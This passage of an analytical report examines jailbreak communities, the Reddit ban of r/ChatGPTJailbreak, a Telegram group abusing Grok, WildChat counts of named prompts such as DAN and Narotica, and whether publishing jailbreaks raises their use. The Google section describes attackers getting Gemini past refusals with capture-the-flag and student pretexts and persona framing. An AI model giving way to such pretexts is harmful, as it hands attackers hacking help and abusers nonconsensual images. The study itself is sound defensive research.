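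PiunikaWeb wrote that the Reddit ban, changes to X's terms and removals on the code-sharing site GitHub looked like "a coordinated effort", but gave no evidence that the companies had consulted one another. In its notice, X attributed the changes to its evolving business, new legal requirements and a wish to make its expectations clearer.

X has since revised its terms again, effective 9 October 2026. ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service*, a machine-written summary of the new version, doesn't mention jailbreaking, so it doesn't establish whether the clause is still there.

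### A Telegram group devoted to Grok

In January 2026, Emanuel Maiberg of the news site 404 Media described a Telegram group whose members look for ways around the safeguards of AI image generators, including Grok. Pixel Envy's blog post *The Telegram Group Jailbreaking Grok* quotes his report and says that members use the loopholes mostly to harass and abuse women. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* also cites Maiberg's finding that Telegram users trade tips for making nonconsensual images.

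Maiberg had followed the community for "a couple of years", so it was active well before Reddit banned r/ChatGPTJailbreak, though some Reddit users may have joined it after the ban. The group also shows that techniques can spread for years without most developers seeing them.

Around New Year, Grok was producing many sexualised images of women on X. Indicator reports that Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, counted roughly one nonconsensual sexualised image a minute in the stream it observed on 31 December, which it called a conservative estimate. The count covers only Grok's output, so it can't be used to work out what share came from tips on Telegram. Grok reportedly answered some very crude requests, and people may have copied these from one another's public posts on X without hearing of the group.

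People made more explicit material with Grok's separate app and website, where results are not public by default. Pixel Envy quotes a WIRED investigation of about 1,200 links to this material, some of them shared on a forum for sexual deepfakes. WIRED found the videos far more explicit than the images on X. A company that relied on public posts would therefore have missed the most serious cases.

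Based on the exploits he saw in the Telegram group, Maiberg expected Grok's problem to "get a lot worse before it gets better". He also called this kind of abuse a cost of doing business with image generators, although some companies prevent more of it than others. Pixel Envy objects to the phrase because a product's design affects how much abuse is possible. An open text box lets people experiment until they find a weakness, whereas a tool that only removes objects from photos gives them much less to experiment with.

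### What earlier Reddit bans did

No published study appears to have measured how much jailbreak activity continued after the ban on r/ChatGPTJailbreak. Research on earlier bans gives some idea of what to expect, though most of it concerns hateful or extremist forums.

In 2015 Reddit closed r/fatpeoplehate, r/CoonTown and several other subreddits for harassment. Chandrasekharan, Pavalanathan and colleagues (2017), in *You Can’t Stay Here*, analysed more than 100 million Reddit posts to study the effects of the bans. Many members left Reddit. Those who stayed used much less hate speech, and the subreddits they moved to saw no significant increase in it. People also created replacement forums, but Reddit quickly banned them, according to *Behavior Change in Response to Subreddit Bans and External Events* (2021).

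The ban therefore worked on Reddit, but its effect on the rest of the internet was less clear. BBC's *Reddit troll ban helped cut hateful speech* reports the researchers' warning that Reddit had made its trolls "someone else's problem" and probably hadn't made the internet less hateful. Many of those who left went to a network that didn't moderate them.

*Do Platform Migrations Compromise Content Moderation?* (Horta Ribeiro, Jhaver and colleagues, 2020) studies two Reddit communities that moved to their own websites. Members of r/The_Donald, a forum for fans of Donald Trump, moved after Reddit stopped most of them from posting in February 2020. Members of r/Incels, a forum for men who blame women or their own looks for their lack of relationships, moved after Reddit banned the forum in November 2017.

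The researchers compared the 120 days before each move with the 120 days after it. They fitted this model to the daily figures:

$$y_t = \alpha_0 + \beta_0 t + \alpha i_t + \beta i_t t.$$

Here $y_t$ is the number of posts or users on day $t$, and day 0 is the date of Reddit's action. The indicator $i_t$ is 0 before that date and 1 afterwards. The earlier level and trend are $\alpha_0$ and $\beta_0$, $\alpha$ is the sudden jump, and $\beta$ is the change in trend. The researchers left out the 15 days on either side of day 0, partly because old members who registered under new names would have looked like newcomers.

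The sudden changes were large:

| Daily figure | r/The_Donald | r/Incels |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | −14,416 (−55%) | −2,651 (−73%) |
| Active users | −4,774 (−65%) | −777 (−116%) |
| Newcomers | −78 (−30%) | −215 (−150%) |

The fall can exceed 100% because the percentages divide the change at the move by the average for the whole period before it, and r/Incels had been growing. It averaged about 670 active users a day, but the daily count was rising by about four each day, so the fitted line had reached roughly 900 by the time of the ban. A loss of 777 from that level is a drop of about 85%.

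Posting can fall sharply on the day a community moves even if the totals before and after the move are similar, provided that posting was rising beforehand and picked up again later. Over its first 120 days, the new Incels site had 2,270 users who posted, compared with 18,088 on Reddit in the 120 days before the ban, but they wrote about 411,000 posts, 15% more than the subreddit's 358,000. The Trump supporters' site had about half as many users as before and only 10% fewer posts.

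Horta Ribeiro and colleagues matched usernames across the old and new sites and found that the people who moved had mostly been heavy posters on Reddit, far more active than the average member. After the move, they posted less. The drop was steepest among those who had posted most, though some of that is to be expected, since people selected for an unusually busy period tend to be less busy in the next one.

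If r/ChatGPTJailbreak followed the same pattern, it lost many casual readers after the ban but fewer of its most dedicated members. That could reduce the use of jailbreak prompts without greatly slowing the creation of new ones. A small group of regulars, like the one in JailbreakHub, can keep working on Discord, but someone who would have copied a prompt from Reddit out of curiosity might not look for a new forum.

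The effects also vary between communities. *Reddit Community Interventions and Cross-Platform Response* (2026) summarises research showing that when part of each community moved to Voat, a site similar to Reddit, members of r/GreatAwakening, a forum for the QAnon conspiracy theory, were more likely to restore their old connections than members of r/fatpeoplehate. Quarantines greatly reduced the number of people joining a forum but did little to change existing members' behaviour.

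Someone who moves to a small site also gives up most of their potential audience, even if all their friends come along. *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities* (2025) found that six general-interest subreddits, such as r/funny and r/gaming, together had 158 times as much activity as their Voat counterparts.

The comparison with jailbreakers is imperfect. The two communities that Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied had leaders who organised the move to a public website, and r/The_Donald's moderators had prepared theirs months earlier. The researchers chose these communities partly because they could still observe them, and noted that a move to private channels would have been much harder to study. r/ChatGPTJailbreak apparently had no warning, and some of its members reportedly went to Discord.

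Members of a political forum may follow one another to a new site to stay together, while someone who visits a jailbreak forum for a working prompt may leave once they have it. Counting posts measures at least part of the harm from hate speech, because that harm lies largely in the posts. The harm from a jailbreak occurs in a conversation with a chatbot, and a member who saved a prompt before 18 December could keep using it without posting anywhere again.

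## Whether publication makes a jailbreak more likely to be used

Publishing a jailbreak prompt gives more people the chance to use it, but many of them will never try it. The developer can also read the post and block the prompt. Use could therefore rise or fall after publication, depending on which effect is larger.

### Expected use before and after posting

The expected number of successful uses in a day is

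$$E = N \times a \times s,$$

where $N$ is the number of people who know the prompt, $a$ is the share of them who try it that day, and $s$ is the share of tries that succeed. For simplicity, each person tries it at most once a day.

Take an invented prompt that only the 50 members of a private chat group know. Someone posts it on a popular forum, where 100,000 people read it, and the developer later patches it:

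| Stage (invented numbers) | People who know it | Share who try it each day | Success per try | Successful uses per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before posting | 50 | 20% | 90% | 9 |
| After posting | 100,000 | 1% | 90% | 900 |
| After patching | 100,000 | 1% | 5% | 50 |

The forum's readers are less interested than the group's members, so they are only a twentieth as likely to try the prompt. But 2,000 times as many people know it, so successful uses rise a hundredfold. Posting would increase use as long as more than one reader in 10,000 tried the prompt each day.

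After the patch, people still get more than five times as many forbidden answers as they did before the prompt became public, even though the prompt's success rate, the measure that most studies report, drops from 90% to 5%.

Expected use also differs from exploit likelihood, which is the chance that anyone uses the jailbreak within a stated period. Before publication, each of the 50 members has an 18% chance of using the prompt successfully on a given day. If they act independently, the chance that nobody succeeds that day is $0.82^{50}$, or about one in 20,000. Exploit likelihood is therefore already close to 100%, and publication can hardly raise it. But if only one careful researcher knows a jailbreak, publication could raise exploit likelihood from almost zero to near certainty.

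The formula gives every use equal weight. Nine people planning a fraud may do more damage than 900 people asking for rude jokes, so a developer would also have to consider what people use the jailbreak to request.

### Public prompts in the *WILDCHAT* logs

Outsiders can't observe how many people know a prompt, but chat logs record how often people try it. Zhao and colleagues identified the seven most prominent jailbreak prompts in their logs of about a million conversations. The fourth column below divides their first count by their second:

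| Prompt | Occurrences | Internet addresses | Occurrences per address | Success rate (toxic replies) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narotica | 3,903 | 211 | 18.5 | 61.8% |
| DAN | 2,337 | 531 | 4.4 | 15.8% |
| NsfwGPT | 1,684 | 294 | 5.7 | 68.3% |
| EroticaChan | 883 | 88 | 10.0 | 65.9% |
| 4chan user | 408 | 56 | 7.3 | 60.8% |
| Alphabreak | 356 | 72 | 4.9 | 38.4% |
| JailMommy | 274 | 45 | 6.1 | 71.2% |

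The paper doesn't specify whether an occurrence is a whole conversation or a single message. Either way, these prompts make up a small part of the logs. If each of the 9,845 occurrences came from a separate conversation, they would account for just under 1% of conversations. The address counts add up to 1,297, or 0.6% of all addresses, but the true share is lower if some people used several of the prompts.

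Small shares can still add up to a lot of use. Multiplying occurrences by success rates gives about 5,100 toxic replies in 388 days, or 13 a day, on a research service much smaller than ChatGPT.

Scaling these figures up to ChatGPT would be a mistake. The research service required no account, which would have suited people who worried that OpenAI might ban them for jailbreaking, but its consent rule may have discouraged others.

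The ranking depends on the measure. DAN came from the most addresses, but Narotica occurred more often because people used it repeatedly. By estimated number of toxic replies, Narotica is first with about 2,400 and DAN is fourth with about 370. A developer estimating use from the number of people who know a prompt would therefore need both the share who try it and the average number of tries per person.

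All seven prompts were prominent, yet the most common occurred 14 times as often as the least common. A developer therefore can't infer much about how often people use a prompt from the fact that it is public.

Several of the names suggest that people wanted erotica. This fits the logs as a whole, where OpenAI's moderation tool classed 88.5% of the toxic user messages as sexual. The counts are much less informative about requests for weapons or malware.

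### Fifty-four jailbreaks among the harmless messages

Piet and colleagues came across jailbreaks in the same logs while collecting harmless messages to test their detector. To remove the jailbreaks, they sent each message to Mistral, a small language model, and checked the replies with OpenAI's moderation tool. They then read the roughly 1,200 prompts whose replies the tool had flagged and found that 54 were jailbreaks. They treated the remaining 19,650 messages in the sample as harmless.

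That is about one jailbreak in every 365 messages, but the true number was probably higher. Nobody read the other roughly 18,500 messages, whose replies the moderation tool hadn't flagged. Some may have contained jailbreaks that Mistral refused, perhaps because their writers had designed them for ChatGPT. Others may have used a jailbreak to make a mild request, or received a harmful reply that the tool missed.

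The figure of 54 is useful because the researchers judged the prompts by reading them, so they could recognise a jailbreak that nobody had posted. But the total doesn't separate people's own inventions from copies of public prompts, so it can't show how much of the jailbreaking in the logs depended on publication.

### A survey of British chatbot users

A survey can reach people who would never let researchers publish their chats. In *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, Grosse and Ebert (2025) used the online research panel Prolific to screen 3,270 UK adults who closely matched the population in age, gender and ethnicity. In June and July 2024, 1,166 of them reported using a chatbot at least once a week. Of these, 906 remained in the final sample after some didn't complete the main survey and the researchers excluded others who had answered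 too quickly or failed a check.

Many people who get around a refusal wouldn't call it jailbreaking, so the survey questions didn't use the word. Respondents first said whether a chatbot had ever intentionally refused a request, and those who said yes were asked if they had tried to get the answer anyway. Of the 351 people who had met a refusal, 114 had tried once, 117 had tried several times, and 107 had not tried.

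The paper gives the share of jailbreakers as a fourth, 27% and 28% in different places. The figures seem to differ mainly because they use different denominators. The 231 people who had tried jailbreaking are 25.5% of the full sample, but 27.7% of the 834 people whose answers about refusals appear in the results.

Their reasons were mostly ordinary. Exploring the chatbot's limits, being entertained and getting particular information were about equally common, and people could give more than one reason. One respondent was using a chatbot to write a book, and it wouldn't describe a gory scene.

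In the survey, 39.3% of those who used chatbots at work said they loaded content there that they hadn't created themselves. The figure for leisure time was 34.9%. The question covered documents, images, pasted text and other material that might carry security risks. No question covered the use of jailbreak prompts written by others, so these figures don't measure the share of people who copied a jailbreak.

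The number of people who had copied a public jailbreak prompt could be far below 231, because respondents who had only reworded a refused request also counted. The survey could also have missed some people who had copied one, since anyone who pasted it in from the start and was never refused would not have reached the second question.

The survey's 25% and the 1% or less in the chat logs can both be right, because the survey counted anyone who had ever tried to get around a refusal, by any method, while Zhao and colleagues counted appearances of seven particular texts. A person who tried once in two years adds one to the survey's figure, just as a person who tried once a week for a month would add one to its count of repeat users. The 25% therefore can't serve as the daily share in the formula for expected use.

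The most relevant result may be that, of the 338 people who answered the second question, 68% had tried to get the answer anyway after a refusal. If so many people try to get around refusals without necessarily looking for a prompt, some of those who copy one from Reddit would probably have tried something else without it.

### Counting jailbreaks by toxicity

Creo and colleagues report much larger numbers. They counted 36,288 successful jailbreaks and 73,941 unsuccessful ones among the 2.2 million conversations in their six datasets, together 5% of the total. They classed a conversation as an attempt if the user's words scored above 0.5 for toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 1, and as a success if the chatbot's words did too.

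Such labels can miss a polite use of the grandma exploit and count a crude request for a sex scene as a jailbreak. Piet and colleagues checked by hand a set of prompts whose replies a moderation tool had flagged, and fewer than 5% were jailbreaks, which suggests that such false alarms could be common. The comparison is rough, because Mistral may refuse less often than the chatbots in the larger study, and Piet and colleagues were looking mainly for reusable prompts. Still, many of the 36,288 successes probably involved no jailbreak prompt.

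Creo and colleagues used these categories to test whether jailbreaks are more complex than ordinary messages. They compared them on measures such as length, variety of vocabulary and readability, using a statistic called Cliff's delta:

$$\delta = P(X > Y) - P(X < Y).$$

Here $X$ is the value for a random message from one category and $Y$ the value for a random message from another. A delta of 0 means neither category tends to score higher, and 1 means every message in the first scores higher than every message in the second. The average over 36 comparisons was 0.016. The largest difference was in length, with a delta of 0.20 between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. If ties are ignored, this means the jailbreak was longer in 60% of random pairs.

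The researchers conclude from this that ordinary users are "stuck" at a certain level of complexity, which gives developers a chance to catch up. They warn that academics could upset this balance by publishing more sophisticated attacks that these users then copy.

The toxicity labels weaken the finding about complexity. If many of the supposed jailbreaks were just explicit conversations, we would expect them to look like ordinary ones. The warning about publication doesn't depend on that finding, because people can paste prompts they couldn't have written, and copying a sophisticated prompt takes no more skill than copying a simple one.

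### What Google saw attackers do

Public logs rarely show who used a jailbreak. Google can identify some users of its chatbot Gemini because its security analysts track the accounts and equipment of government-backed hacking groups. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) describes how such groups from more than 20 countries used Gemini, mostly for common tasks such as research, translation and fixing code.

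The analysts found only "a handful of cases" in which attackers tried public jailbreak prompts. The attackers pasted in the text and changed the final instruction, for example to request ransomware. People on Reddit used these universal jailbreaks in the same way. According to Google, all the attempts failed.

One group pasted public prompts into Gemini and added basic coding tasks. Gemini wrote a program that converted data from one format to another, but refused to write it in a different programming language. The group then used another public prompt to ask for a tool to overwhelm websites with traffic. Gemini refused again, and the group gave up on that session.

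Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes attackers who had more success with stories they made up themselves. A group linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a computer system the group had already broken into. Gemini refused at first, but gave useful information after the group claimed to be in a capture-the-flag contest, a game in which security specialists practise hacking. The group kept using this excuse when asking for help with phishing and attacks on particular software. An Iranian group posed as a student with a university project or as the writer of an article on cybersecurity.

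People can retell these excuses in a sentence and fit them to any request, as they can with the grandma exploit. The attackers didn't need to copy a long prompt from a forum, although they could have picked up the idea there.

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) reports similar activity. One group looking for flaws in internet routers told Gemini to act as a security expert, a technique Google calls "persona-driven jailbreaking". Like DAN, this gives the chatbot a role, but the role is a plausible profession rather than a character without rules. The report doesn't give a success rate.

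The same report describes attackers who register accounts automatically and switch between them, which makes banning an account less effective. Another group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software flaws. Those prompts weren't necessarily jailbreaks, but they show that one determined user can far exceed the formula's single daily try.

In February, Google (2026) announced that it hadn't observed "direct attacks" on leading AI models by government-backed groups. "Direct attacks" can't include every attempt to talk a chatbot out of a refusal, since Google's earlier and later reports describe several.

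Google has an interest in showing that its safeguards work, and it gave no exact number, only "a handful". Its analysts can describe only the groups they have identified, and a jailbreak that made a request look innocent might have escaped their notice too. But Google also reported that the contest excuse had worked, which makes its account of the failed public prompts more believable.

A contest among people trying to break a model's safeguards gives similar evidence. In the data from *Guarding the Guardrails*, participants used DAN-type prompts 22 times and succeeded seven times (32%), though with so few tries the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 16% to 53%. They used Benign Context Framing, which puts a request in a harmless setting, 240 times. It was the only technique that, used alone, succeeded at least once on each of the nine tasks.

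Skilled attackers may therefore gain little from the publication of another long jailbreak prompt, but less skilled people could gain more, including customers of criminal services that put a jailbreak prompt inside a chatbot. Google's reports are mainly about government-backed groups, so they are weaker evidence about less skilled people.

### Separating publication from other causes

No published study appears to compare how often people used a jailbreak before and after it became public. The *WILDCHAT* logs can't provide this comparison for DAN, because they begin in April 2023, four months after Walker's post.

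The exact copies in those logs are still strong evidence that sharing caused people to use those particular texts. Two people are very unlikely to write the same long prompt independently, so somebody must have shared each one, in public or in private, before strangers could paste it.

It is much less certain that sharing increased the total amount of jailbreaking. Someone who hadn't found Narotica might have used NsfwGPT, written their own prompt or given up. The survey suggests that many people try to get around refusals anyway, and many novices in the experiment by Yu and colleagues succeeded without an example. If most users would have found another way, publication mainly changes which jailbreak they use.

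A developer deciding which jailbreak to patch first only needs to know how much people use each one, but a researcher deciding whether to publish a jailbreak also has to consider what readers would have done if it hadn't been published.

Famous jailbreak prompts may be used more than obscure ones partly because they work better. If effective prompts spread further and stay in circulation longer, as Shen and colleagues suggest, they get more use both because more people know them and because people who try them use them again. A researcher who simply compared public prompts with private ones would attribute both effects to publication.

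Private prompts also tend to be missing from the comparison. Researchers can find a public prompt in a chat log by searching for its text, but they don't have the text of a prompt that never left a closed Discord channel. This makes published prompts seem to account for a larger share of use than they do. The vote model based on JailbreakChat has the same problem because it divides all of its imaginary users among prompts on one public list.

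Publication could even reduce use if it leads to a quick fix. In the invented case, the private prompt gets 9 successful uses a day, or 3,285 in a year if nobody discovers it. After posting, it gets 900 a day until the developer patches it. If the patch stops it completely, publication lowers the year's total only if the patch arrives within

$$\frac{3{,}285}{900} = 3.65 \text{ days}.$$

How thorough a patch is can matter more than how quickly it arrives. If 5% of tries still succeed and people keep trying as often as before, the 50 remaining uses a day add up to 18,250 over a year. Even with an immediate patch, a published prompt would then be used more than five times as much as a secret one. In reality, many people would give up on a prompt that fails 19 times out of 20, but others would reword it, as users did with DAN.

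Publicity sometimes gets a developer's attention, as Vaibhav Kumar found, but developers can also learn about jailbreaks from their own records. Google, for example, reports that it strengthened Gemini and its classifiers after seeing attackers use the contest excuse. Publication helps most when a developer ignores private reports and doesn't examine its logs closely.

The effect of publication should also depend on how many people already know the jailbreak. *Blind Compliance* (2026), which compares persona-based jailbreaks with coercive control in abusive relationships, reproduces a jailbreak prompt whose creator publicly takes credit for it. The paper argues that reproducing the prompt is unlikely to do much harm, since such prompts are already "freely available and widely distributed" among jailbreakers, and that security researchers could learn something new from the analysis.

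The claim that publishing an old jailbreak prompt adds little risk is a judgment, not a measurement, but it makes sense. If 100,000 people already know a prompt, an academic paper that introduces it to 1,000 more raises the number by 1%. If only 50 people had known it, the same paper would multiply the audience by 21. The argument can't justify publishing a new jailbreak, and it is weaker if the paper's readers are more likely to use the prompt than the people who already knew it.

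A developer with full records could test the effect of publication directly. It would search its logs for a prompt and its close variants in the weeks before and after the first public post, up to the day of the patch. It would also need similar prompts that stayed private over the same weeks, because use could rise simply because the chatbot was gaining users. The estimated effect would be

$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{published prompt's use after} \,/\, \text{its use before}}{\text{private prompts' use after} \,/\, \text{their use before}}.$$

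In an invented example, daily use of the published prompt rises from 10 to 300 while use of comparable private prompts rises from 10 to 20. Since use of the private prompts doubles without publication, publication would have multiplied use by 15, not 30.

Comparable prompts would be hard to find. Prompts that researchers had reported in confidence would be a poor choice, because the developer would probably have patched them. Prompts that the developer had noticed in its own logs but not yet blocked would be better, provided that nobody had chosen to publish the published prompt because it worked unusually well. The calculation also fails for a prompt with zero use before publication. The developer could still count how many people started using such a prompt and how soon, which is the information it would need to decide how quickly to respond.
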